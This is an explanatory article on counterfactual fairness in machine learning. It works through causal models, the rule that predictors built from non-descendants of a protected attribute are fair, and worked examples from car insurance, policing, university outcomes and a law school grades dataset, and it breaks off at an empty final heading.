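# Counterfactual fairness through auxiliary prediction models: choosing inputs to meet causal fairness constraints

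## Fair prediction as a choice of inputs

A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's race, sex or other protected attribute been different, while everything the attribute does not influence stayed as it was. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced this standard with insurance, lending, hiring and policing in mind, and proposed a way to meet it. The designer first works out which information the protected attribute affects, then trains a predictor only on information the attribute does not affect. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (Helwegen, Louizos and Forré, 2020) calls this predictor an auxiliary model. Its inputs alone determine which fairness constraint it satisfies.

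In the literature, A denotes the protected attribute, X the other recorded features, Y the outcome and Ŷ ("Y hat") the prediction. The designer controls Ŷ but not Y, which is what actually happens in the world.

The simplest remedy for discrimination, called fairness through unawareness, is to leave A out of the inputs and change nothing else. But other features carry the same information, so a model without a race column can still treat people differently by race. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that someone's address often predicts race with fairly high accuracy, and that choice of vocabulary can reveal gender.

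The recorded outcome may also result from unfair treatment. Kusner and colleagues imagine a city that wants to estimate crime by neighborhood to allocate police. Its analyst merges police arrest records with a registry of residents' race and neighborhood, and sets Y = 1 for anyone with an arrest. Because of historical housing segregation, race affects where people live. Neighborhoods with more police have more arrests. Some people with Y = 0 may therefore have committed crimes without being caught, and a model that predicted Y perfectly would reproduce the pattern of policing. Fairness criteria that compare Ŷ with Y, such as equal error rates across groups, do not correct for this bias in Y.

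Demographic parity avoids the trouble with Y by not using Y at all. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1), so checking it takes only the predictions and group memberships. But it is a criterion for groups, and as Loftus and colleagues note, satisfying it can mean treating two otherwise very similar people differently because their protected attributes differ. It also doesn't involve any account of why the features differ between groups, which is where counterfactual fairness starts.

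### Causal models and interventions

The account takes the form of a structural causal model, which has three parts. V is a set of observed variables, such as race, neighborhood and test scores. U is a set of unobserved background variables, which represent whatever is particular to the person and which nothing in V causes. F is a set of equations, one for each observed variable, and each equation gives that variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of background variables. Given the values of U, the equations determine every variable in V. A probability distribution over U then describes a population.

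A causal graph represents the equations by an arrow into each variable from every other variable in its equation, and no chain of arrows may loop back to its start. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. The descendants of A are the variables reachable from A by following arrows forward, and all others are non-descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) counts every variable as a descendant of itself. That convention is useful here because otherwise A would count as a non-descendant of itself.

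Most of the assumptions in such a graph are in its missing arrows. As the computer scientist Judea Pearl explains in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), a missing arrow rules out any influence, whereas an arrow only allows for one, whose size can be estimated from data. Calling a feature a non-descendant of race is therefore a strong claim that no chain of causes, however long, runs from race to that feature.

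An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. In the encyclopedia's example, the flame of a gas grill depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. Suppose the gas is on high and the meat is coming out well done. To model somebody forcing the flame to low, one replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leaves the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas knob stays on high. An intervention can change only the variable it sets and that variable's descendants, and the central proof below depends on this property.

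Some statisticians conclude that race cannot be a cause because nobody can intervene to change a person's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many narrower changes, some of which can be made individually. For instance, an employer can randomize the names on job applications, which changes the race that a recruiter perceives.

Interventions on a whole population yield only average effects, which can hide effects on individuals. Loftus and colleagues construct a case in which a background variable splits people into equal halves. The outcome equals A for one half and 1 − A for the other. Whether everyone's A is set to 1 or to 0, half of them get the outcome 1, so the average effect of A is zero even though changing A flips every person's outcome. A standard that protects individuals therefore has to compare the same individual under two values of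 A.

### Counterfactuals in three steps

Such a comparison is a counterfactual about what would have happened to this person if A had been different, given what did happen. Working it out takes three steps.

1. **Abduction.** Use the person's record to infer their background variables.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for A with the alternative value.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute the other variables from the altered equations and the inferred background variables.

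In the equation X = A + U, A is 0 or 1 and X is a score. For a person with A = 1 and X = 3, abduction gives U = 3 − 1 = 2. Action then sets A to 0, and prediction gives X = 0 + 2 = 2, which is the score this person would have had if A had been 0.

The record does not always determine U. If luck on the day (L) also affects the score, so that X = A + U + L, then many combinations of U and L fit a score of 3. Abduction assigns each combination a probability, and applying the remaining steps to every combination gives a distribution of counterfactual values.

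Even the clean version makes an assumption, which Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. The equation X = A + U gives each person a single U that applies whichever value A takes. A rival equation could give each person a separate error term for each value of A. No experiment can distinguish the two equations, but under the rival the score might have been 2 or something else. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a similar variant, in which abduction recovers one underlying variable and the remaining noise is drawn afresh, because a passing disturbance, such as a neighbor who distracts a student from homework, need not recur in the counterfactual world.

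### The definition

Let r stand for a person's record, meaning the actual values of their features X and their protected attribute A, and let a be the value of A in that record. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every record,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid r) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid r)$$

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take. The subscript is the value to which an intervention sets A. To the right of the bar, both sides carry the same record r, because that record is the evidence about U. In words, given everything on file about this person, the distribution of the prediction is the same whether A keeps its actual value or takes another.

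For the person with A = 1 and X = 3, a predictor that equals X gives 3 in fact and 2 in the counterfactual. It fails counterfactual fairness, although it never uses A and so satisfies unawareness. A predictor that equals U gives 2 in both cases and passes.

A second person has A = 0, X = 3 and U = 3. The predictor that equals U gives this person 3 and the first person 2. The predictor is counterfactually fair, yet it gives different predictions to two people with the same score and different protected attributes. Kusner and colleagues anticipate that this will puzzle readers. The definition restricts only differences between predictions for the same person under two values of A, whereas this comparison is between two people who have the same X but different U.

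Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, says they chose this form partly to make plain that conditioning on A is legitimate, and to counter the habit of hiding it. Plecko and Bareinboim had objected that equal distributions are too weak for an individual standard, and that the two predictions should be equal for each value of U. Silva answers that the two versions differ only in cases with no practical use, such as a predictor that takes its random noise from one source when A = 0 and from another, statistically identical source when A = 1. The versions coincide for a predictor that has no random noise of its own and is computed from U and observed non-descendants of A, so the dispute hardly affects how anyone builds one.

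### Why non-descendants are enough

The definition is a test for a finished predictor. A lemma in the 2017 paper turns it into a building rule: *if Ŷ is a function of non-descendants of A, then Ŷ is counterfactually fair.*

To prove this, let W be any non-descendant of A. Abduction comes before the intervention, so both sides of the definition start from the same distribution over the background variables U, the one that fits the person's actual record. Action then replaces only the equation for A. For a fixed value u of the background variables, W depends only on its own equation and those of its ancestors. A is not one of those ancestors, so W has the same value under a and a′. The same is true of any set of non-descendants together, and therefore of any function of them, including Ŷ. Averaging over the same distribution of u then gives Ŷ the same distribution on both sides, as the definition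 requires.

Background variables qualify automatically, because nothing in the model causes them. The designer can compute U from A and X, even though both are off limits as direct inputs, because the calculation only finds a quantity that would have been the same under any value of A. Kusner and colleagues suggest treating U as though it had been measured from the start. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) states the lemma in graphical terms, with Ŷ added to the causal graph as another variable and constructed so that it is not a descendant of A.

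The rule also allows causes of A as inputs, which can be awkward. If race is the protected attribute and the mother's race is a cause of it, the lemma allows the mother's race because it is a non-descendant of A. Kusner and colleagues respond that the designer should then add the mother's race to the protected set. Silva has since stressed that this is advice and not part of the definition, which takes the choice of protected attributes as given.

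The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Ŷ can use a descendant of A and still be fair if the effects of A on Ŷ cancel out. For the person above, the predictor X − A uses both A and its descendant X, yet it gives 3 − 1 = 2 with the actual values and 2 − 0 = 2 with the counterfactual ones. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, build a general method on such cancellation. They compute each person's counterfactual features and give the predictor a symmetric function of the actual and counterfactual values, whose result does not depend on their order. The average is one such function. For this person it is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, and it would still be 2.5 had A been 0, because the two values would have swapped places.

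This adds little freedom, since X − A equals U and 2.5 is U + ½. In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider the case where A and U are independent and the record determines U exactly. They prove that a predictor computed from X and A is then counterfactually fair if and only if it gives the same value for a person and for that person's counterfactual, which means its value can vary only with U. The lemma is therefore stricter than necessary about which columns of the data a predictor may use, but in this case it is close to exact about which information the predictor may use. Silva takes a similar view, calling it conceptually immaterial whether the predictor uses U or the full set of values that X would take under each value of A.

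### Causal model first, auxiliary model second

The lemma yields a recipe with two stages. In the first, the designer draws the causal graph from knowledge of the domain, chooses the form of the equations, fits them to data and infers each person's background variables by abduction. The second stage is ordinary supervised learning on a restricted set of inputs. The designer picks a type of model g with adjustable parameters θ, which could be a logistic regression or a neural network, and finds the θ that minimizes

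$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(y_i,\; g_\theta(U_i, w_i)\right) \mid x_i, a_i\right].$$

Here w<sub>i</sub> stands for person i's observed non-descendants of A, and ℓ is a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the recorded outcome. The expectation averages over the uncertainty about U<sub>i</sub> that remains after abduction. Kusner and colleagues named their implementation FairLearning.

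Helwegen and colleagues fit the two stages in sequence because they worry that fitting both at once would let the fairness constraint distort the causal estimates, for example by exaggerating the influence along unrestricted paths.

Loftus and colleagues deliberately leave the structural equation for Y out of the second stage. The predictor cannot use Y for a new person, and the recorded outcomes supply everything needed to fit it during training. Suppose that in the running example Y = 2U − A, so that unfair treatment lowers Y by one point for everyone with A = 1, and that half the population has A = 1 regardless of U. Without knowing this equation, the designer can minimize squared error on U alone and get the prediction 2U − ½, which is 3.5 for the person with U = 2. That person's actual outcome is 3, and it would have been 4 had A been 0, but the prediction is 3.5 in either case. More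 data would not remove the remaining half-point error, because it comes from the effect of A on Y that the predictor must not reproduce.

A designer can also pursue counterfactual fairness without restricting the inputs. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) describes generating counterfactual versions of each person and penalizing the predictor during training whenever its results for them differ. The penalty discourages unfairness, but Zuo and colleagues criticize such methods because they do not guarantee exact fairness. Restricting the inputs does guarantee it, provided the causal model is right.

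Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a "variable selection" procedure. It restricts the information the predictor may use and does not change the loss function. Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that flips a coin is counterfactually fair but useless. A designer can still look for the most accurate predictor that the permitted information allows, or add further constraints. Once the inputs are settled, the designer can change the loss function or replace a regression with a neural network without having to establish fairness again.

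The most useful inputs are often quantities that the causal model has to construct, rather than existing columns in the data. These inputs are only as fair as the causal model is accurate. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) tests this by fitting a predictor on noise terms under a model with no hidden common causes, then evaluating it under a model that includes them. The predictor is fair by design under the first model, but under the second its predictions for people and for their counterfactuals no longer agree.

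An auxiliary model may draw on three kinds of input:

- **Observed non-descendants** are features on record that A does not affect; using them takes only a rough ordering of causes, but in many problems there are few of them or none.
- **Inferred background variables** are the values of U that abduction recovers from the record, and through them the predictor can use what a descendant of A reveals about the person apart from A.
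- **Fair descendants** are variables that A affects only along causal paths that someone has judged acceptable, and a predictor that uses them directly satisfies a path-specific version of the definition in place of the original.

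## Car insurance: why removing the protected attribute is not enough

Kusner and colleagues first illustrate counterfactual fairness with a hypothetical car insurer that wants to predict each customer's accident rate, Y. Aggressiveness, U, causes accidents and makes people prefer red cars. People of one race are more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer can see the car, X, and could ask for the customer's race, A, but cannot observe aggressiveness. The causal graph is A → X ← U → Y.

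X is a descendant of A, so a predictor that uses X as it stands has no guarantee of fairness. U is a permitted input, but the insurer has to infer it. A linear version of the example shows what happens when the insurer tries the simpler course of deleting race:

$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U$$

Let α = β = 1 and γ = 2. Half the customers have A = 1 and half have A = 0, so Var(A) = 1/4. U is independent of A, with mean 0 and variance 1. X is a score for how red the car is, and Y is the accident rate relative to the average, so a negative Y means a safer driver than average.

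### Predicting from the car alone

Suppose the insurer drops race and fits a straight line to X by least squares. The slope is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\beta\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\alpha^2\mathrm{Var}(A)+\beta^2\mathrm{Var}(U)} = \frac{2}{1.25} = 1.6.$$

The line has to pass through the averages of X and Y, which are ½ and 0, so the prediction is 1.6X − 0.8.

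A driver with U = 1 has a true accident rate of 2. If this driver has A = 0, the car's score is 1 and the prediction is 0.8. If the same driver had A = 1, the car's score would be 2 and the prediction would be 2.4. Race changes the prediction by 1.6 even though the driving is identical. The two groups' average predictions also differ by 1.6, although their average accident rates are equal. The line is also inaccurate, with a mean squared error of 4 − 2²/1.25 = 0.8.

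A cleverer curve would not help. Kusner and colleagues note that any non-constant function of X alone is unfair in this world, because changing A always changes X. (Strictly, a function that repeats itself at intervals of exactly α would escape, but no insurer would want one.)

A high X can come from aggressiveness or from race. A and U are independent among customers as a whole, but not among customers whose cars are equally red. At X = 2, a driver with A = 0 must have U = 2, while a driver with A = 1 must have U = 1. So once the insurer knows the color of the car, race helps predict accidents, even though it has no effect on them.

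*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives a general formula for the price when an insurer leaves out the protected attribute A. The best price based on X alone is an average of the best prices for each group at that X, weighted by each group's share of the people with that X. In the example, the right price at X = 2 is 4 for drivers with A = 0 and 2 for drivers with A = 1. Under the fitted line, both pay 2.4. If A adds nothing to the prediction once X is known, the group prices are equal and leaving A out does not change the price.

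Real insurance data suggest that omitting the protected attribute is usually not harmless. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, studied about 768,000 insured vehicles in Québec and treated a low credit score as the protected attribute. They estimated that if insurers only omitted the score, most customers would get a modest rebate, but a vulnerable minority could pay 15–30% too much. In the worst-affected segment, inexperienced drivers without property insurance, the median overcharge was $70 on average losses of $540.

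Removing a protected attribute can reverse a gap between groups. In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025) fitted models to 100,000 motor policies with gender as the protected attribute. Women's average premium was below men's when gender was included and above men's when it was removed. Boonen, Fan and Quan attribute this to the model's use of age as a substitute for gender.

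Removing the protected attribute and some of its substitutes may still not be enough. In 2019 Michigan banned car insurers from using certain characteristics unrelated to driving, such as zip codes and credit scores, to set prices. The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* (2024) reports that insurers still charged their highest rates in the neighborhoods with the most Black residents. We can't tell from this pattern which variables produced it, but the article notes that insurers could still use "insurance scores" based on credit information.

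### Adding race back

In the red car world, the insurer can solve the problem by using race. Rearranging the equation for X gives U = (X − αA)/β, and therefore

$$Y = \gamma U = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}X - \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}A.$$

Least squares with both X and A as inputs finds this formula because the formula fits the data exactly. Here the prediction is 2X − 2A, which equals 2U. The driver with U = 1 gets 2·1 − 0 = 2 if A = 0 and 2·2 − 2 = 2 if A = 1. Race no longer affects the prediction, and the mean squared error falls from 0.8 to 0, so including race as an input improves both fairness and accuracy.

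The fair formula includes A only to remove the effect of race on X, although the coefficient on A looks like a racial discount. Silva concludes that a predictor should in general use the protected attribute in this indirect way, to work out U. Whether the law allows an insurer to do so is a separate question.

The same thing happens when the insurer makes a yes-or-no decision. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Teuber and Beckert (2023) replaced color with engine power and race with gender. Engine power is 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness, where gender is 0 or 1 and aggressiveness is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The accident score is 20 × aggressiveness, and the insurer wants to raise the premium if the score exceeds 12. They analyzed the program code of two classifiers together with this causal model. The classifier that used only engine power would have decided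 differently for 36% of drivers if their gender had been different, compared with 0% for the one that also used gender.

The 36% is roughly what we would expect from the equations. Gender shifts engine power by 3, while aggressiveness contributes up to 8. A cut-off on engine power will therefore treat a driver differently by gender if the driver falls within a band covering about 3/8 of the range of aggressiveness.

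The effect of race still cancels out if chance also affects the color score, so that X = A + U + noise. The regression then puts a smaller coefficient on X and shrinks the coefficient on A to match, which makes the prediction a multiple of U + noise. This prediction is less accurate but still fair, because race affects neither U nor the noise.

Including race in a linear regression offsets its effect on X only if race shifts everyone's X by the same amount. But a car is either red or not, and a change of race would change the color of some people's cars but not others'. The race term lowers the prediction equally for everyone with A = 1, including people whose race did not affect the color of their car. The insurer would instead need to infer U from a causal model suited to a yes-or-no variable.

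### When the protected attribute affects the outcome

Regression on X and A worked because race had no effect on accidents. The policing example adds one arrow to the red car's graph, from X, which is now the neighborhood, to Y, which is now recorded arrests. In linear form, Y = γU + θX. Substituting for X gives

$$Y = (\gamma + \theta\beta)U + \alpha\theta A.$$

X and A together still determine U, so an unrestricted regression on them reproduces this expression exactly, with zero error. Its prediction for the same person shifts by αθ when race changes, because the regression has also learned the pattern of policing.

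Kusner and colleagues add an example of a university predicting its students' success after graduation. Talent (U) raises grades (X) and later success (Y). Social discrimination by gender (A) also affects both, so Y = γU + ηA. An unrestricted regression on X and A again reproduces the outcome exactly, and its prediction changes by η with gender. The supplement to the 2017 paper prints different coefficients on U for these two regressions. Those coefficients do not follow from its own least-squares formula, but its conclusion that both predictors are unfair still holds.

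A fair predictor in either world has to be a function of U alone, and some error is then unavoidable. For any function g(U) in the policing world, the error splits into two parts:

$$Y - g(U) = \big[(\gamma+\theta\beta)U + \alpha\theta\,\mathbb{E}[A] - g(U)\big] + \alpha\theta\,\big(A - \mathbb{E}[A]\big).$$

The first part depends only on U. The second has mean zero and is independent of U, so the cross term vanishes when the error is squared and averaged. The best choice of g makes the first part zero by predicting (γ + θβ)U plus the average contribution of race. This leaves an added mean squared error of α²θ²Var(A). By the same argument, the best fair prediction for the university is γU + ηE[A], with an added error of η²Var(A). In each case, the added error is the squared effect of A on Y times the variance of A. It was zero for the red car because A had no effect on Y. A more general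 formula covers nonlinear models.

The table uses the earlier numbers, with θ = 1 and η = 1. In the university example, A = 1 is the gender that discrimination favors. "Shift" is the change in the same person's prediction when A goes from 0 to 1, and "error" is the mean squared error.

| Example | Outcome | X alone | X and A, unrestricted | Best function of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 2U | shift 1.6, error 0.8 | shift 0, error 0 | shift 0, error 0 |
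| Policing | 2U + X = 3U + A | shift 2.6, error 0.8 | shift 1, error 0 | shift 0, error 0.25 |
| University | 2U + A | shift 1.8, error 0.2 | shift 1, error 0 | shift 0, error 0.25 |

Deleting A produces the largest shift in all three worlds. In the policing world, it also makes predictions less accurate than the fair predictor's. In the university world, it makes them slightly more accurate, because grades carry some of gender's effect on later success. This advantage depends on discrimination affecting grades and success in the same direction. If the gender favored in grades were held back afterward (η = −1), the error from using grades alone would rise to 1.8, while the fair predictor's would stay at 0.25.

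The university's two predictors that use gender have similar formulas: 2X − A for the unrestricted one and 2X − 2A + ½ for the fair one. Ordinary regression produces the unrestricted one because it fits the recorded outcomes better. The fair predictor's larger coefficient on A has to come from the causal model, which specifies how much of X is due to gender.

This is why the method needs two stages. The designer first regresses X on A and keeps the residual, the part of X that A does not explain. In these examples, the residual is U up to a constant. The designer then regresses Y on the residual alone. This gives the fair predictor in all three worlds, whereas a single regression of Y on X and A gives it only for the red car.

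This works only if the first stage is an ordinary regression. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) examines an earlier method by Komiyama and colleagues, who used ridge regression in their experiments. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients toward zero, which leaves the residuals correlated with the protected attribute, and the correlation grows with the amount of shrinkage. If shrinkage reduced the estimate of α from 1 to 0.8, for instance, the residual would be U + 0.2A, and the red car prediction would again change with race, by about 0.4.

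Even a perfect residual removes only the influence of race. In the policing example, the fair predictor's coefficient on U is 3, of which 2 is the direct effect of U on arrests. The remaining 1 arises because U also affects where people live, and so how heavily the police patrol around them. Kusner and colleagues let U include socioeconomic factors, so someone who lives in a heavily policed neighborhood because of poverty still gets a higher prediction for living there. The predictor also still estimates arrests rather than crimes.

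The equations don't determine whether the effect of A on Y through X is unfair. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) describes a transport department that decides who gets a license by measuring people's driving ability and predicting their accident rates from it. If the protected attribute affects driving ability, counterfactual fairness forbids using the measured ability directly. The paper concludes that counterfactual fairness is not necessary for a fair decision. This case has the same graph as the policing example, with ability in place of neighborhood, and the algebra would lead to the same loss. But poor driving is a reason to refuse someone a license, while living on a heavily patrolled street is no reason to suspect them of a crime. This is a good objection to applying the original definition everywhere. The path-specific version addresses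 it by letting the designer declare the path through driving ability fair.

### The same person or the same features

Comparing the premiums of two customers who match on everything except race is the wrong test for counterfactual fairness, though it is a natural way to audit an insurer. Customers who share X but differ in A also differ in U, so a fair predictor gives them different results. Kusner and colleagues show that when X = A + U and the predictor is λU, the gap is λ times the difference in A. A counterfactual changes A for the same driver and lets the car change as a result. Silva adds that the matched comparison isn't a causal effect on anybody, since the same person would not in general have the same X under both values of A.

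The matched test can fail a fair predictor and pass an unfair one. For red cars with X = 2, the fair predictor 2X − 2A gives 4 to a driver with A = 0 and 2 to a driver with A = 1, so it fails. The unfair predictor 1.6X − 0.8 gives both drivers 2.4, so it passes, as does any predictor that does not use A.

Boonen and colleagues make this error in recent work. They define counterfactual fairness correctly, but measure it by grouping policyholders with similar features and comparing the average predictions for men and women in each group. One of their models replaces each feature with its residual after a regression on gender, which is the first stage described above. This model scores badly on their measure. They call the result counterintuitive and attribute it to a mismatch, because the groups are based on the original features while the predictions are based on the adjusted ones. But a fair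 model should produce this mismatch, as the red car example shows. The bad score is therefore not evidence that the model is unfair, though the model would be fair only if gender had no influence on the residuals.

Some remedies for proxy discrimination aim at equality between matched customers. The Markup describes a "discrimination-free" method in which the insurer fits a model with race included, predicts each customer's cost under every race while keeping their other features fixed, and averages the predictions. In the red car example, averaging 2X − 2A over the two values of A gives 2X − 1, so two people with the same car get the same price. But the same driver's price would change by 2 if their race were different, compared with 1.6 when race is deleted from the model, and the mean squared error is 1 instead of 0.8.

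Côté and colleagues measure overcharges in Québec against this averaged price, so their figures also compare prices at fixed features. In the red car example, drivers with A = 1 pay 0.8 on average when the insurer deletes race and 1 under the averaged price. This measure would therefore count the deletion as a discount for them, even though their average accident rate is 0 and both prices are too high.

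The averaged price makes more sense when X is a legitimate basis for the decision, whatever caused it. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) gives the example of an employer that sets salaries by years of education, using past data in which pay also depended on ethnicity. If the analyst leaves ethnicity out, the estimated value of a year's education includes some of the effect of past discrimination. If the analyst includes ethnicity and then deletes its term from the finished formula, the value of education is estimated correctly, and people with equal education get equal pay. Salaries still reflect any effect of ethnicity on how much education people receive. An employer might defend this by arguing that education makes people better at the job, but an insurer can't make a similar argument about car color, which doesn't affect how well people drive.

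## Law school grades: three ways to find usable inputs

The red car, policing and university examples all used made-up equations. For a test on real records, Kusner and colleagues used a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The survey gives each student's race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT), college grade-point average (GPA) and average grade in the first year of law school (FYA). The task is to predict FYA, as a school might when choosing among applicants, without letting race or sex influence the prediction. FYA is standardized, so a score of zero is roughly average.

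Kusner and colleagues assume that race and sex affect all three academic measures. On a poster about the work, they cite research on how this can happen with race: a lack of minority teachers affects minority students' results, class placement may differ, and teachers may believe that students have behavior problems. As in the university example, the protected attributes therefore affect both the features and the outcome. Neither deleting race and sex nor adding them to an ordinary regression gives a fair predictor.

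### The FairLearning algorithm

FairLearning takes a dataset and a causal model that the designer has already fitted. It then runs as follows.

1. **Sample.** For each student, draw m values of the background variables U from P(U | x, a), their distribution given the student's features and protected attributes. If no formula for this distribution exists, Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard simulation technique, can draw the values.
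2. **Augment.** Replace each student's record with m copies, and attach one of the sampled values of U to each copy.
3. **Fit.** Train the predictor g on the enlarged dataset, with the recorded outcome y as the target. Its only inputs are U and any observed non-descendants of A.
4. **Average.** For a new applicant, report the average of g over the distribution of U given that applicant's record.

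Race, sex and the two scores affect the result only through the distribution of U. The outcome y can help to fit the causal model, but it is not used to infer U, even for past students whose grades the school already knows. Kusner and colleagues explain that this is because a new applicant has no first-year grade yet.

The fitting and averaging steps do not quite match, because the algorithm trains a predictor on noisy inputs and then averages the noise away. Suppose Y = 2U, where U has variance 1, and M, the best estimate of U from the record, has variance 0.6. A sampled value of U is correlated with the true value only through M, so a straight line fitted to the sampled values has slope 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the reported prediction is 1.2M. Its mean squared error is 1.98, compared with 1.6 for the best prediction from M, which is 2M. A designer can avoid this by giving the predictor M itself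 as its input, as *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* does on these data.

### Level 1: observed non-descendants

Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumptions a designer can make to find inputs for the predictor. Level 1 uses only observed features that the protected attributes do not affect. It requires only a rough causal ordering of the features. The law school data has no such features, so a Level 1 predictor would give every applicant the same prediction.

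Level 1 removes the variables that race and sex influence, while fairness through unawareness deletes race and sex but keeps those variables. The two are easy to confuse because both delete columns. Silva calls them diametrically opposed and objects to a later paper that substituted one for the other.

Level 1 can greatly reduce accuracy even when some features remain usable. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, applied it to the final mathematics grades of 395 pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools, with gender as the protected attribute. In the causal graph that an algorithm estimated from the data, gender affected study time, which affected the first-period grade. Kim and Kim therefore excluded both earlier grades, along with several other features. The typical error of a linear regression rose from 2.03 to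 4.17. Most of the information in an earlier grade presumably has little to do with gender, but Level 1 requires discarding the whole grade. The other two levels are meant to keep the part that gender did not cause.

### Level 2: a latent variable called knowledge

At Level 2, the designer postulates an unobserved cause of the recorded features, based on knowledge of the domain. For law students, Kusner and colleagues chose a single variable K, which they call knowledge. With R for race and S for sex, the model is

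$$\begin{aligned}
K &\sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,1)\\
\text{GPA} &\sim \mathcal{N}(p_0 + p_1 K + p_2 R + p_3 S,\; \sigma)\\
\text{LSAT} &\sim \text{Poisson}\big(e^{\,t_0 + t_1 K + t_2 R + t_3 S}\big)\\
\text{FYA} &\sim \mathcal{N}(f_1 K + f_2 R + f_3 S,\; 1)
\end{aligned}$$

N(μ, σ) is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the Poisson distribution is a standard model for counts. The coefficients on K, R and S measure how strongly each shifts a result. Kusner and colleagues estimated these coefficients and each student's K with Stan, a program for fitting probabilistic models. The resulting predictor, Fair K, uses K as its only input.

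The central fairness assumption, in the first equation, is that K has the same distribution whatever a student's race and sex. The model therefore attributes every difference between groups' average scores to race and sex, and none to K. This is hard to reconcile with calling K "knowledge". If a lack of minority teachers leads minority students to learn less, what they know is a descendant of race, and Fair K is not allowed to use it. K has to mean something closer to what a student would have known under equal treatment. Silva has since written that such interpretations can help at Level 2 but are in general "for didactic motivation only."

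The last equation also overstates how much first-year grades vary around their expected value. It sets the standard deviation at 1, but even Fair K, the least accurate predictor in the experiment, has a typical error of only 0.929.

### Level 3: residuals

Level 3 assumes a fully deterministic model, in which each feature equals a function of its causes plus an error term. For the law school data, GPA, LSAT and FYA each have an equation of the form

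$$\text{score} = d_0 + d_1 R + d_2 S + \epsilon,$$

with separate coefficients for each of the three and separate error terms ε<sub>G</sub>, ε<sub>L</sub> and ε<sub>F</sub>. The error terms are independent of race and sex but may be correlated with one another. As in the two-stage regression for the policing and university examples, the designer regresses GPA and LSAT separately on race and sex and keeps the residuals as estimates of ε<sub>G</sub> and ε<sub>L</sub>. A further regression predicts FYA from these two residuals. Kusner and colleagues call this predictor Fair Add.

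As an invented example, suppose the first two regressions give GPA = 3.3 − 0.3R + 0.1S and LSAT = 37 − 8R − S, where R and S are each 0 or 1. A student with R = 1 and S = 1 has a GPA of 3.4 and an LSAT score of 34. The equations predict 3.1 and 28 for this student's group, so the residuals are ε<sub>G</sub> = 0.3 and ε<sub>L</sub> = 6. If the last regression gives 0.4ε<sub>G</sub> + 0.05ε<sub>L</sub>, the predicted FYA is 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.42.

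If this student's race had been R = 0, the same equations and error terms would have given a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 42. The group predictions would have been 3.4 and 36, leaving the same residuals of 0.3 and 6, so the model's prediction would still have been 0.42. A model that applied the same weights to the raw scores would have predicted a value 0.52 higher.

The assumption that race shifts everyone's score by the same amount fails near the top of the scale. Under this assumption, a classmate with R = 1 and a GPA of 3.9 would have had a 4.2 with R = 0, but college grades usually stop at 4.0. Level 3 also treats the whole residual as belonging to the student. If 2 of our student's 6 extra LSAT points came from luck on the day, the counterfactual score includes those 2 points too.

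One advantage of Fair Add over more detailed models is that it doesn't depend on how the scores affect one another. *FairPFN* (2025) uses a different causal graph for these data, in which GPA also affects LSAT and LSAT affects FYA, on the grounds that the scores come in that order. Suppose the LSAT equation includes a term c × GPA. Substituting the GPA equation gives an LSAT equation with different weights on race and sex and an error term of cε<sub>G</sub> + ε<sub>L</sub>. Race and sex affect neither part of that error term, so the residual from the same regression is still a permitted input. As long as the equations are linear, Fair Add is counterfactually fair under both graphs.

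It is more vulnerable to bias from how people entered the dataset. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, whom Silva quotes, imagine a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone with this disability who still does well enough to apply to law school is probably exceptional. But a regression on applicants compares this person with other disabled applicants, who are also exceptional, so the residual looks average. The regression underestimates the effect of the disability because the people most held back by it never applied.

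Silva replies that the designer can build the model on the assumption that nobody would have scored lower without the disability. A disabled candidate then gets a prediction at least as high as that of a non-disabled candidate with the same score, provided that predictions never fall as scores rise. This defends the definition well, but it helps Fair Add less, because Fair Add takes the size of the effect from the regression. The law school survey covers only students who were admitted, so the same problem could affect the estimates for race.

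### How much accuracy the fair models lose

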